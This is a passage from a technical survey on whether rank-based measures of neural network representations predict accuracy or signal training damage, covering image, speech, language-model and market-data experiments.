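| ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.60 | (0.18) |
| Food-101 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Flowers-102 | (0.09) | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Places-365 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| EuroSAT | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Across all models, RankMe is a weak guide. Within one family of architectures, it looks excellent, and 23 of the 24 correlations are significant. The highest figures are for the RegNets, all of which Arputharaj and colleagues class as supervised. (The four families contain 234 models, and the remaining 26 belong to other architectures.)

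Among the other measures, α-ReQ predicted accuracy poorly. Its correlation with accuracy on Flowers-102 was about 0.3 or −0.3, depending on which part of the spectrum was used for the fit. On three of the six datasets, accuracy was significantly higher for exponents further from 1, contrary to the idea that an exponent near 1 is best. The condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, correlated with accuracy mainly because it affects the least-squares solver. Most of that correlation vanished with the nearest-neighbour classifier.

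### How width creates a correlation

The strong correlations within families are probably due largely to network size. RankMe can't exceed the number of coordinates in the vector, and within a family, larger and more accurate networks tend to have longer vectors. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 produce 512 coordinates per image, while ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 produce 2,048. RankMe can separate these two groups because one has more coordinates.

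Rank and accuracy can be highly correlated across a set of networks even if they are unrelated among networks of the same size. Suppose there are 50 small and 50 large networks, and every large network has a higher rank and a higher accuracy than every small one. If rank and accuracy are unrelated within each group, Spearman's correlation over all 100 is about 0.75.

Arputharaj and colleagues also grouped the models by the length of their vectors. In the three groups with up to 1,792 coordinates, RankMe had no significant positive correlation on any of the six datasets. In the group between 961 and 1,792 coordinates, its correlation was significantly negative on EuroSAT (satellite images) and Flowers-102. RankMe did better only above 1,792 coordinates, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.63 on three datasets. That group still spans lengths from just under 2,000 to almost 5,000, so differences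 in length could explain those correlations too.

Dividing RankMe by the number of coordinates doesn't solve the problem. For RegNets, it makes the correlation with accuracy significantly negative on four datasets, including EuroSAT, where the correlation falls from 0.80 to −0.83. This doesn't mean that low rank is good. If a wider network uses more directions but a smaller share of those available, it scores higher than a narrower network before the division and lower after it, regardless of their features.

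Pooling can also hide a correlation. Suppose rank and accuracy rise together perfectly within each of two families of 50 networks, but every network in the first family has a higher rank and a lower accuracy than every network in the second. The correlation over all 100 is about −0.5. A similar effect could explain why RankMe does so much worse over all 260 models than within families. It could also affect the groups by width, since each mixes architectures. A fair test needs to hold architecture and width fixed, as Garrido and colleagues did by training one ResNet-50 encoder with different settings.

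### Rank among the self-supervised models

RankMe does poorly on the 32 self-supervised models, which are the most relevant to it. Two other measures of how evenly the vectors spread out do much better. One is the stable rank, computed after subtracting the mean. The other, Self-Cluster, compares the squared cosine similarities between all pairs of vectors with what random directions would give. It is 0 when the vectors spread evenly over a sphere and 1 when they all coincide.

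| Dataset | RankMe | Stable rank | Self-Cluster | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | (0.23) | 0.66 | −0.81 | −0.69 |
| ImageNet | (0.33) | 0.43 | −0.73 | −0.46 |
| Food-101 | (0.15) | 0.75 | −0.91 | −0.73 |
| Flowers-102 | (−0.18) | 0.89 | −0.89 | −0.88 |
| Places-365 | 0.41 | 0.52 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
| EuroSAT | 0.62 | 0.37 | (−0.25) | (0.28) |

Arputharaj and colleagues put Self-Cluster in a separate category from the measures based on a spectrum, but it is really a rank measure in disguise. Scale all vectors to length 1 without subtracting the mean, and let $R$ be their participation ratio. With many samples and $d$ coordinates,

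$$\text{Self-Cluster} \approx \frac{1/R - 1/d}{1-1/d}$$

So for a given $d$, a low Self-Cluster is equivalent to a high participation ratio. Diffusion spectral entropy, another of the seven measures, has a correlation of −0.998 or stronger with Self-Cluster in these data.

Among self-supervised models, higher rank seems to go with higher accuracy on most datasets, but only when the measure gives strong directions more weight than RankMe does. This may be because RankMe differs little between spectra that are fairly flat. For 1,000 eigenvalues that decay as $i^{-0.2}$, RankMe is about 994, close to the 1,000 of a perfectly flat spectrum, while the stable rank is only about 313. Many real networks of roughly this width have a spectrum that is mostly flat with a sharp drop at the end, so RankMe can barely distinguish good models from very good ones.

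I wouldn't lean on these 32 models too heavily, though.

The self-supervised models include DINO, VICReg and Barlow Twins encoders trained on ImageNet and much newer ones trained on more than a billion images. Newer recipes and more data might both improve accuracy and spread the vectors more evenly, so the two could be correlated without one causing the other. At least three models that the published list labels as self-supervised were fine-tuned on ImageNet, probably with its labels. In a group this small, three models can noticeably shift a correlation.

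Neither measure works as well for the 209 supervised models. Self-Cluster has no significant correlation with accuracy on any dataset, and the stable rank has a positive one only on Food-101 and Flowers-102. RankMe has significant correlations of 0.24 to 0.52 on five of the six datasets, but these are calculated across networks of very different widths.

### Intrinsic dimension

Over all 260 models, the most consistent predictor of accuracy was intrinsic dimension, which is not a measure of rank. Models with lower intrinsic dimension tended to have higher accuracy, and the correlation was significant on all six datasets. It was strong on Flowers-102 (−0.76), ImageNet (−0.63) and CIFAR-100 (−0.60), moderate on Food-101 (−0.37) and weak on EuroSAT (−0.21) and Places-365 (−0.18).

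*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of coordinates that can specify a data point without losing much information. A point on the surface of a sphere has three coordinates in space, but latitude and longitude are enough to locate it, so the intrinsic dimension is 2. Methods that measure variance along straight directions would give 3. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) notes that principal component analysis, which works this way, gives the correct intrinsic dimension only if the data lie on a flat surface. Effective rank has the same limitation.

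The gap between the two can be as large as one likes. Give each input a single number $t$ between 0 and $2\pi$, and let its vector be

$$(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \dots,\ \cos 50t,\ \sin 50t)$$

If the values of $t$ are evenly spaced, the 100 coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, so RankMe and the covariance effective rank are both exactly 100. But the vectors all lie on one closed curve parameterized by $t$, so their intrinsic dimension is 1.

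Arputharaj and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension with a method called TwoNN, which uses only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Let $\mu_i$ be the second distance divided by the first. On a surface of dimension $D$ with locally even density, these ratios follow a known distribution, and the best estimate from $N$ points is

$$\hat D = \frac{N}{\sum_i \log \mu_i}$$

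In many dimensions, the space around a point grows so quickly with distance that its two nearest neighbours are nearly equally far away. The estimate is 10 if $\log\mu_i$ averages 0.1, meaning that the second neighbour is roughly 10% further away than the first, and 20 if it averages 0.05. TwoNN somewhat underestimates the true dimension when it is above 20.

Arputharaj and colleagues suggest that a low TwoNN value goes with high accuracy because it reflects how well the representation separates the classes. A likely reason is that, in a good model, an image's nearest neighbours mostly show the same kind of object. TwoNN then measures how many ways images of one kind can differ, and much of that is nuisance variation such as lighting and pose. Effective rank also counts the directions that separate one kind of object from another.

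For example, suppose a network places 100 classes along 100 perpendicular directions, and images within a class differ slightly in five ways. The effective rank is close to 100, and the intrinsic dimension is about 5. If a second network keeps 15 more kinds of small variation within each class, its intrinsic dimension is about 20, but its effective rank is nearly the same. The second network's features give a linear probe or nearest-neighbour classifier more irrelevant variation.

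This explanation fits the pattern across datasets, since the correlation is strongest for object recognition and weak for scenes and satellite images. With the nearest-neighbour classifier, the correlation among self-supervised models was even positive on EuroSAT, at 0.52. Variation that hinders object recognition may help distinguish types of land.

Network size explains only part of the relationship. After Arputharaj and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters, the correlation weakened from −0.60 to −0.43 on CIFAR-100 and from −0.37 to −0.21 on Food-101. It persisted on ImageNet and disappeared on Places-365. Unlike RankMe, intrinsic dimension also kept significant correlations in all four width groups on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Flowers-102, but among ResNets its correlation was significant on only two datasets.

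A low intrinsic dimension can't be good in itself, because a network whose embeddings collapse onto a line has an intrinsic dimension of 1. The 260 models are all published, so presumably few of them have collapsed. In a set of training runs where some collapse, the correlation could easily have the opposite sign.

### Speech models and the choice of layer

In speech, different tasks work best with different layers of a network, so it would be useful to be able to choose the layer by its rank. In *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank*, Aldeneh, Thilak and colleagues (2024) tested this on HuBERT, which learns by predicting cluster labels for masked stretches of audio. They trained nine versions that differed in the number of clusters and the amount of masking, saved a checkpoint every 20,000 steps up to 300,000, and measured four of the network's layers.

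HuBERT produces a vector for each short stretch of audio. Aldeneh and colleagues summed these vectors over time to get one vector per recording, then computed RankMe on 10,000 recordings. Rank rose throughout training in every layer they measured, quickly at first and then more slowly. The table gives Kendall's τ between rank and performance.

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | All four together |
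|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemes (LibriSpeech) | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Phonemes (TIMIT) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Keywords | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Speaker identity | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

Within each layer, higher rank goes with better performance on every task, but this doesn't hold between layers. Deeper layers have higher rank from early in training, with averages of 158 in layer 0 and 290 in layer 9 after about 10,000 steps. Yet layer 3 is best for identifying speakers, and layer 6 is best for recognising phonemes. For keywords, pooling the layers gives a lower correlation between rank and performance than any single layer has, much as in the example of the two families.

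Each correlation within a layer combines checkpoints from the whole of training, and both rank and performance improve with time. These correlations show that rank can indicate that training is making progress, as the step count would, but not how useful rank would be for choosing among the nine finished versions.

In *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance*, Whetten, Maison and colleagues (2025) avoided this by comparing models after the same number of steps. They trained 30 versions of BEST-RQ, another masked-prediction model for speech, with different batch sizes and amounts of masking. They computed rank both from one summed vector per recording and from all the individual vectors. The table gives the correlation between rank and the error rate of a small network trained on the frozen model, so a negative number means higher rank goes with fewer errors.

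| Task | Training steps | Summed vectors | All vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing English | 50,000 | −0.75 | −0.93 |
| | 200,000 | −0.74 | −0.63 |
| Transcribing Basque | 50,000 | −0.39 | −0.89 |
| | 200,000 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Verifying speakers | 50,000 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| | 200,000 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Summing over time can remove much of what changes within a recording, such as individual sounds, while keeping what stays constant, such as the voice. That may be why the rank of all vectors was the better guide to transcription at 50,000 steps, but it doesn't explain why the order reversed for English by 200,000 steps.

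Rank was a useful early predictor of errors in transcribing English. The rank of all vectors at 50,000 steps had a correlation of −0.90 with the error rate at 200,000 steps, compared with −0.30 for the training loss. However, a quick test with labels at 50,000 steps predicted the final error rate even better, with a correlation of 0.95. Rank may also partly reflect the amount of training audio, because batch sizes differed and some models had trained on eight times as much audio as others after the same number of steps.

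The Basque correlation vanished at 200,000 steps, when the best and worst models differed by only 2.8 points, which leaves little for any measure to predict. Like Aldeneh and colleagues, Whetten and colleagues found that the layers where rank correlates best with performance aren't the most useful layers for the task. Their transcription figures come from layer 12, and correlations for transcription were highest in the first and last layers, so a less favourable layer would have given weaker results.

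Higher rank went with better speaker identification in HuBERT but with more speaker verification errors in BEST-RQ. The tasks and models differ, and 90% of the BEST-RQ models had error rates within one point of each other, so the BEST-RQ result could be fragile. The HuBERT correlation might be positive only because later checkpoints have both higher rank and better features.

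## Tests in which the damage is known

Even if rank correlates with quality across finished models, it may not reveal that a single training run is going wrong. Testing whether it does requires a run whose features clearly get worse and a measure of quality good enough to show when. Three studies from 2026 include such runs. The first uses encoders trained on images that a simulator builds from three known numbers, the second uses a language model damaged on purpose, and the third uses encoders of market data trained past their best checkpoints. In most of these runs, rank rose or barely moved as quality fell.

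### Synthetic images with three known factors

In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Nilotpal Kakati trained small LeJEPA encoders on simulated images from a particle detector. Each image shows where a particle deposits its energy in four detector layers, with a 64×64 pixel grid for each layer. Three numbers determine the pattern: the particle's energy and two shape coordinates, which set how the deposit spreads over depth. The simulator places 100 random points in each layer according to that pattern. The two views of an image share the same three numbers and differ only in the random points.

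At every checkpoint, Kakati fitted a linear probe to predict these three factors from the representation. The probe's score on new images is R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the factor's mean. Kakati calls the average R² over the three factors "readability".

Training lasted 300 epochs and used freshly generated images throughout, so the encoder couldn't overfit to a fixed training set. In nine of ten runs that differed only in their random seed, readability rose, then fell abruptly by 0.14 to 0.28, and never returned to its peak. Across the 28 declining runs in the paper's later tests, the median peak was 0.97 and the median final value was 0.77. An untrained encoder reaches 0.56 on such images, so training had added about 0.41, and the decline removed roughly half of that.

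Over the same epochs, the training loss kept trending downward and the RankMe of the representations rose. Kakati examined 13 declining runs more closely, the nine above and four with a wider projector. In all 13, RankMe was higher at the end than shortly before the decline. Part of this rise could come from the shrinking share of the mean, which was the strongest direction in the uncentred representations. But after centring, RankMe still rose in 11 of the 13 runs, and so did the covariance effective rank.

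The rank of the embeddings did not indicate the decline either. Their median RankMe was above 15.9 out of a possible 16 both before and after it, as expected, since SIGReg acts on them directly.

To check whether the information had only changed form, Kakati also tried two small neural networks as probes. Both showed the same decline, and in 12 of the 13 runs neither beat the linear probe at the final checkpoint. Some other probe might still recover the factors, so the test shows that they became harder to read, not that the encoder erased them.

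### Eleven signals during the decline

Kakati tracked eleven label-free signals: RankMe, the training loss, SIGReg, the features' standard deviation, LiDAR and the six remaining measures from Arputharaj and colleagues' comparison. On eight of them, 25 declining runs scored better than 10 runs without a decline at every checkpoint after the decline began.

The two groups weren't perfectly matched, since the shape coordinates came from a standard normal distribution in 19 of the 25 declining runs but only 4 of the 10 others. Which group scores better on SIGReg also depends on how one lines up the two groups in time. Even so, most of the signals would have led someone comparing these runs to prefer the damaged encoders.

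α-ReQ was the clear exception, because it moved further from 1 and rated the declining runs worse. It can rise together with RankMe because the two measures emphasise different parts of the spectrum. Kakati's fit for α-ReQ skipped the nine largest eigenvalues, whereas RankMe depends heavily on the strongest directions.

Kakati then ran three standard methods for detecting abrupt changes on every signal. An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs of the start of the decline. For several signals, the table gives only the best result, chosen after all methods and variants had been run.

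| Signal | Timely alarms in 26 declines | False alarms in 13 runs without a decline |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 9 | 2 |
| α-ReQ, uncentred | 9 | 5 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 9 | 6 or 7 |
| RankMe | 6 | – |
| LiDAR | 3 | – |

Some of these successes could be luck. The checkpoints were ten epochs apart, so an alarm at any of three checkpoints would count as timely for a given decline. An alarm at a random checkpoint would be timely about 11% of the time in a 300-epoch run and about 23% in the runs that Kakati cut off at 150 epochs. Random alarms would catch roughly three to six of the 26 declines, about as many as LiDAR and RankMe did.

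Choosing a checkpoint by rank worked no better. In all 28 declining runs, RankMe was highest at or after the start of the decline. R² at that checkpoint was a median of 0.21 below the best checkpoint's, the same shortfall as at the final checkpoint. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest loss or the highest LiDAR also gave a shortfall of 0.21. α-ReQ picked early checkpoints, where the shortfall was small in the declining runs and a median of 0.029 in the others. However, almost any rule that stops early would do well when more than half of the runs decline.

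One version of LiDAR did flag nearly all of the declines. LiDAR normally compares groups of views made the same way as the training views. In Kakati's first evaluation, the images in each group mistakenly shared only their energy and had different shapes. With these groups, LiDAR flagged 23 to 25 of the 26 declines on time and raised at most one false alarm.

The representations therefore contained a clear trace of the damage. But building such groups requires knowing the factors in advance, and nobody knows them for ordinary photographs. LiDAR computed from these groups also rose during the decline, so using it as a quality score would still have favoured the damaged checkpoints. It rose because the groups differed mainly in energy, which made one direction dominate the spectrum. As energy became harder to read from the representations, that direction weakened and the spectrum evened out.

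### A single lost direction

All three factors became harder to read, but the encoders had mostly lost only one combination of them. Scale each factor to unit variance and call the shape coordinates $z_1$ and $z_2$ and the logarithm of the energy $e$. The lost combination was close to

$$0.51\,z_1 - 0.65\,z_2 + 0.57\,e$$

If an encoder lost this combination completely and kept everything perpendicular to it, the R² of each factor would drop by the square of its coefficient, which is 0.26 for $z_1$, 0.42 for $z_2$ and 0.32 for $e$. When Kakati chose checkpoints by training loss, the median drops were 0.15, 0.29 and 0.20, or between 57% and 70% of those predicted. This fits an encoder that has lost much of one direction and little else.

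Kakati recorded 56 declines across all settings, and nearly the same combination disappeared in 55 of them. In the 13 runs examined closely, the other two independent combinations stayed almost perfectly readable.

Losing one direction barely changes effective rank. Even if all 96 directions of a representation were equally strong, effective rank would fall only to 95. If their strengths were unequal, a slight evening-out among the remaining directions could easily outweigh the loss. But the lost direction was one of the three that mattered for reading the factors.

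### What prevented the decline

The decline disappeared when the two views had similar rather than identical shapes. In one such setting, the shape coordinates of the two views had a correlation of 0.9, and none of six runs declined even after 1,000 epochs. (There was no matching set of 1,000-epoch runs with identical shapes.)

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that LeJEPA's best solution recovers Gaussian factors linearly if the correlation $\rho$ between the two views' factors is strictly between 0 and 1. A feature that is linear in a factor then has a correlation of $\rho$ between views, while a suitable polynomial feature of degree $k$ has a correlation of only $\rho^k$. With $\rho=0.9$, a cubic feature's correlation is 0.73, so the agreement loss favours the linear feature, which a linear probe can read.

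When $\rho=1$, both correlations are 1 and this preference vanishes, so an encoder could replace a readable feature with a distorted one without reducing agreement. But the theorem describes the best solution, not the path training takes, and in Kakati's experiment the energy stayed identical in both views even when the shapes differed. This argument is therefore only a plausible part of the explanation.

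Whether readability declines also depends on the training objective. Ten masked autoencoders with the same encoder design, trained on such images for 300 epochs, all finished at their peak readability. With LeJEPA, readability declined in nine of ten runs at the SIGReg weight of 0.02 used in the main runs, but in only three of ten at the recommended 0.05. RankMe still rose in those three.

This test shows that an encoder can lose useful features while its rank rises, but it gives little evidence of how common such losses are. The encoders had only 0.7 million parameters, all the images came from one simulator, and each image had two views, whereas LeJEPA's recommended recipe uses ten. Kakati couldn't check contrastive training because a SimCLR model learned nothing on these images. However, a companion paper, *Shared Is Not Enough* (2026), found that a factor shared by both views became less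 readable under a variant of I-JEPA than under variants of SimCLR and BYOL. It also isn't clear which of Kakati's settings photographs resemble, since some factors in them, such as the object's category, are often identical in both views and others differ slightly.

### Massive activations in language models

Wang tested rank on a much larger network, the language model Qwen3-0.6B, by deliberately fine-tuning it badly. Before looking for damage, Wang had to deal with a measurement problem. Even in the undamaged model, the covariance effective rank at layer 14 is only 1.06, because one direction carries 99.5% of the variance.

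The cause is a few extremely large activations inside the network. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, a short text produces about 40,000 activations at a given layer, and at most four of them are massive. The largest is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The massive activations occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

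Massive activations hardly depend on the text. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their average values, LLaMA2-7B's mean accuracy on five tasks stayed at 69%. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy to 37%. The model evidently needs these values only as constants.

A single very long vector is enough to dominate the spectrum. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a simple bound. If the first token's squared length is $c$ times the sum of all the other tokens' squared lengths, the strongest direction accounts for at least

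$$\frac{c}{c+1}$$

of the total. For a share of 99.5%, $c=199$ is enough. In a passage of 256 tokens whose other vectors all have equal length, the first vector would have to be about 225 times as long as each of them.

With so much variance in one direction, the other 1,023 barely affect the covariance effective rank. The table shows its lowest and highest possible values when that one direction holds 99.5% of the variance, along with the corresponding values of centred RankMe.

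| How the other 0.5% of the variance is spread | Covariance effective rank | Centred RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| All in one direction | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| Evenly over 1,023 directions | 1.07 | 227 |

The covariance effective rank was 1.06. It could hardly have been higher, however rich the rest of the representation was, and it had almost no room to fall if something went wrong, because its minimum is 1. Wang measured a centred RankMe of 121, which had room to rise or fall.

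The link between a huge first-token vector and a concentrated spectrum isn't limited to Qwen3. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found it in models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters. They tested the cause in LLaMA3 8B by removing one layer's contribution to the first token, which kept that token's vector at an ordinary length. The entropy of the spectrum then stayed at about 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In two Pythia models, the effect appeared around step 1,000 of pretraining. A middle layer's covariance effective rank could therefore drop sharply at that point only because massive activations had formed.

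To correct this, Wang rescaled every token's vector to the same length. At layer 14, this raised the covariance effective rank to 309 and the uncentred RankMe from 120 to 718. Rescaling had little effect at the last layer, because the model already normalises its vectors there.

### Fine-tuning that damages the model and raises rank

For the main experiment, Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on Dolly, a collection of instructions with responses. Healthy runs used the whole collection at a normal learning rate. One kind of damaged run used a learning rate 15 times as high, and another repeated the same eight examples about 500 times each. A fourth kind of run used only one type of question. Wang trained each kind for 1,000 steps with each of three seeds, then measured loss and last-layer rank on 256 held-out passages.

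| Training | Held-out loss | Centred RankMe | Covariance effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.530 | 812.6 | 174.8 |
| One type of question | 2.586 | 816.4 | 179.4 |
| Learning rate too high | 3.153 | Lower by 3.6 standard deviations | 183.2 |
| Eight repeated examples | 4.429 | 877.9 | 329.2 |

Repeating eight examples raised the held-out loss by 75%. Since the loss is an average negative log-probability, the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 8% to 1.2%. Yet centred RankMe rose in all three seeds, and the covariance effective rank nearly doubled. Higher rank is usually taken as a sign of better features, so choosing a model by rank would have meant choosing the one with the highest held-out loss.

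The high learning rate also caused real damage, but it lowered centred RankMe. The covariance effective rank rose slightly, within the variation between seeds. Healthy fine-tuning had lowered this measure from 192 in the original model to 175, so a fall isn't a reliable sign of damage either.

With eight repeated examples, variance moved from the strongest direction into weaker ones. The largest eigenvalue fell from 84.8 to 74.5, while the total variance rose from 650 to 820. After rescaling, each vector has a squared length of 1,024, which equals the total variance plus the squared length of the mean vector. The squared length of the mean therefore fell from about 374 to 204, and the vectors of different tokens became less alike. Wang reports this redistribution but doesn't explain why overfitting would cause it. The measurements cover only held-out text, so they don't show what happened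 to the vectors of the eight memorised examples.

In a second set of runs, Wang trained normally for 300 steps and then switched to the high learning rate. Whether RankMe rose or fell again depended on centring. Over the next 600 steps, centred RankMe fell in all three seeds, by 4.7, 6.7 and 16.4. The original, uncentred RankMe rose by 14.4 and 10.5 in two of the seeds and fell by 1.5 in the third.

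### Raising an alarm for any change in rank

If damage can move rank either way, an obvious fix is to treat any unusual change as a warning. Wang tested such a two-sided monitor on runs that branched off after 300 healthy steps. Besides the two kinds of damage above, one branch switched to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, at eight times the normal learning rate. The monitor followed five statistics, including centred RankMe and the covariance effective rank, every 10 steps. For each one it kept a running total

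$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

where $z_t$ is the distance from the healthy average in standard deviations. A second total, with the sign of $z_t$ reversed, catches falls. An alarm goes off when either total passes a threshold. Healthy runs with two of the seeds set the averages and thresholds, and runs with the third seed tested them.

The monitor raised an alarm in all nine damaged runs within 60 steps. A monitor triggered only by a fall in centred RankMe would have missed all three runs on repeated examples. But in eight of the nine runs, the held-out loss passed its threshold before the monitor raised its alarm or at the same time. In the ninth, the alarm came one measurement before the loss passed its threshold.

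This is weaker evidence against early warning than it looks. In six of the nine runs, the loss passed its threshold at the first measurement after the switch, so no warning could have preceded it. Only the runs on repeated examples left room for an earlier warning. Slower damage would be a fairer test, but the monitor's lag of 10 to 50 steps behind the loss in the GSM8K runs is not encouraging.

A language model's loss on held-out text is also an unusually strong alternative to a rank monitor, because it needs no labels and directly measures how well the model does its job. Joint-embedding image models have no equivalent, as Kakati's runs show, so a rank monitor that adds little for language models might still be useful for image models.

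False alarms were a more serious problem. The monitor raised one in the healthy test run for every seed, at steps 60, 460 and 450, while the loss never raised any. Healthy runs settle at slightly different ranks, and the running total turns a small constant difference into an alarm. If a healthy run sits 2.5 standard deviations above the average of the other two, the total grows by 2 at each measurement and reaches 12 after 60 steps. Measuring changes from the branching point removed one of the three false alarms. More healthy runs for calibration would probably help, since two show very little of the normal range. In a simulation with 12 independent statistics and two calibration series, thresholds that gave no false alarms during calibration produced a false alarm on new healthy data 98.5% of the time.

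In two of the three GSM8K runs, centred RankMe fell far enough to trigger an alarm within 30 steps, but in all three it later rose and finished above its value at the switch. The direction of the change therefore depends on when it is measured. These models also got better at maths while getting worse on Dolly, so whether they were damaged depends on the task.

The results of Wang's audit should apply widely, because they follow from the measures' definitions and from massive activations, which many models have. The evidence that rank rises under damage is more limited, since it comes from one model of modest size, one kind of overfitting and three seeds. Wang fine-tuned a finished model, so the result doesn't show that overfitting during pretraining would have the same effect.

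### Market data and early stopping

*FinRegimeBench* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested effective rank as a signal for when to stop training. Its encoders turn 30 days of market data, described by a few dozen volatility and correlation statistics, into a short vector (16 numbers in the standard setup). Clusters of these vectors should correspond to market regimes, such as calm and turbulent periods. The adjusted Rand index measures how closely the clusters match the regimes, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping.

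Han and Qu trained five encoders for 500 to 1,400 epochs instead of the benchmark's usual 100, and computed effective rank from the singular values of the centred embeddings.

| Training method | Epoch of best clustering | Epoch of highest rank | Fall in rank by the end | Fall in Rand index by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 100 | 200 | 4.3% | 0.128 |
| SimCLR with variance and covariance terms | 200 | 200 | 1.0% | 0.022 |
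| Barlow Twins with a variance term | 400 | 1,200 | 0.1% | 0.054 |
| VICReg with Barlow Twins' decorrelation | 200 | 500 | 0.0% | 0.028 |
| BYOL | 800 | 1,400 | 0.0% | 0.058 |

Clustering got worse in all five runs, but rank never fell by more than 5%. In four of them, rank peaked after clustering had started to decline. Han and Qu also tried stopping at the first checkpoint where rank was more than 1% below its highest value so far, but this did not consistently improve on training to the end. In three of the runs, rank finished within 0.1% of its peak, so the rule would have stopped them only if rank had dipped earlier and recovered.

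The small changes in rank are unsurprising because the benchmark clusters the embeddings themselves, and four of the five losses contain terms that spread those embeddings out or decorrelate them, as SIGReg did in Kakati's runs. Rank measured on the representation, before the projector, might have changed more.

It is less certain that the encoders got worse. Each fall compares the best checkpoint with the last one, and the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. Each score is also the best of six ways of clustering the vectors. Each method had only one run, and most of the falls are small. When Han and Qu resampled the market periods in the main benchmark, the intervals for a single comparison with the raw statistics typically extended at least 0.10 in either direction. The labels are also only proxies, such as fixed thresholds on a volatility index, and the evaluation period in the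 cryptocurrency data contained only two regimes.

The VICReg run's fall of 0.128 is the most convincing of the five, and rank also fell most in that run. Even there, rank peaked at epoch 200, after clustering had peaked. Han and Qu conclude that effective rank is useful for filtering out collapsed models but is of limited help in choosing a checkpoint. Their data support the second point only for small encoders on one kind of financial data. Repeating the runs with several seeds would show how much of the decline is real.

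## Experiments that change rank on purpose

To learn whether raising rank improves features, researchers have to change rank and measure accuracy, because monitoring a run can't show this. Several recent methods raise rank during training, and a few experiments remove directions from finished models. In these experiments, higher rank often comes with better features, but the size of the improvement is barely related to the size of the rise, and sometimes accuracy falls.

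### A predictor that starts near the identity

De Melo Costa and colleagues designed ResidualPred using their theory of drive and decay, in which large predictor weights make the encoder's directions shrink. They write the predictor's weights as

$$\mathbf{W}_p = \mathbf{I} + \Delta\mathbf{W}_p$$

with $\Delta\mathbf{W}_p$ close to zero at the start. Early decay then depends on the data and the masking, not on how large the predictor's random weights happen to be.

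A transformer needs one more change. Its attention layers normally start out mixing all tokens (here, the vectors of individual image patches) almost equally, which averages away the differences between patches. ResidualPred adds a large number $\beta$, such as 10, to the score that each token gives itself:

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\Big(\frac{\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{K}^\top}{\sqrt d} + \beta\,\mathbf{I}\Big)\mathbf{V}$$

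Here $\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{K}^\top$ contains the ordinary attention scores and $\mathbf{V}$ the content that tokens pass on. With 64 tokens and otherwise equal scores, standard attention gives each token a weight of about 1.6% on itself, and $\beta=10$ raises this to 99.7%. Each token passes through almost unchanged at first, and the predictor learns how much to mix in from the others. This learning is essential. Runs with a frozen ResidualPred collapsed, probably because a predictor that stays near the identity carries almost nothing from the visible patches to the hidden ones.

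De Melo Costa and colleagues compared ResidualPred with SIGReg in a pilot on the full ImageNet. They trained a small vision transformer for 30 epochs, with five seeds per setting.

| Training | RankMe of representations | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 107 | 25.2% |
| I-JEPA with SIGReg | 186 | 29.2% |
| I-JEPA with ResidualPred | 189 | 31.7% |
| I-JEPA with both | 207 | 32.2% |

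The four settings rank in the same order by embedding rank and by accuracy. But SIGReg and ResidualPred raised embedding rank by nearly the same amount, with a difference smaller than the spread between seeds, and their accuracies differ by 2.5 points, which is several times the spread. Either ResidualPred improves the features in some way that embedding rank doesn't reflect, or SIGReg fills some of the new directions with variation that doesn't help classify ImageNet.

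Longer training narrowed ResidualPred's lead. After 90 epochs, the standard predictor had about the same rank and accuracy as ResidualPred had after 30, so part of the gain could come from faster training. While rank and accuracy are both rising, anything that speeds up training will raise both at a given epoch, even if neither affects the other.

ResidualPred improved accuracy by about four points on each of three smaller image sets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. It also adds no loss term, so it is a useful change to I-JEPA whether or not rank is the reason it works.

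### Pushing embeddings out of crowded regions

Kappiyath, Sreelatha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization*, introduced EBReg, which acts on the entropy of the embeddings more directly. It adds Gaussian noise to each embedding, $\tilde h = h+\sigma\epsilon$, and trains a small network to predict the noise. From this prediction, one can compute the score $s(\tilde h)$, which points towards places where noisy embeddings are more common. The encoder then minimises

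$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{agree}} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[s(\tilde h)^\top \tilde h\big]$$

with the score treated as fixed. The second term moves embeddings against the score, out of crowded regions. If the score is exact, this is gradient ascent on the entropy of the noisy embeddings. Normalisation fixes their overall scale, because otherwise the encoder could raise entropy just by making the vectors longer.

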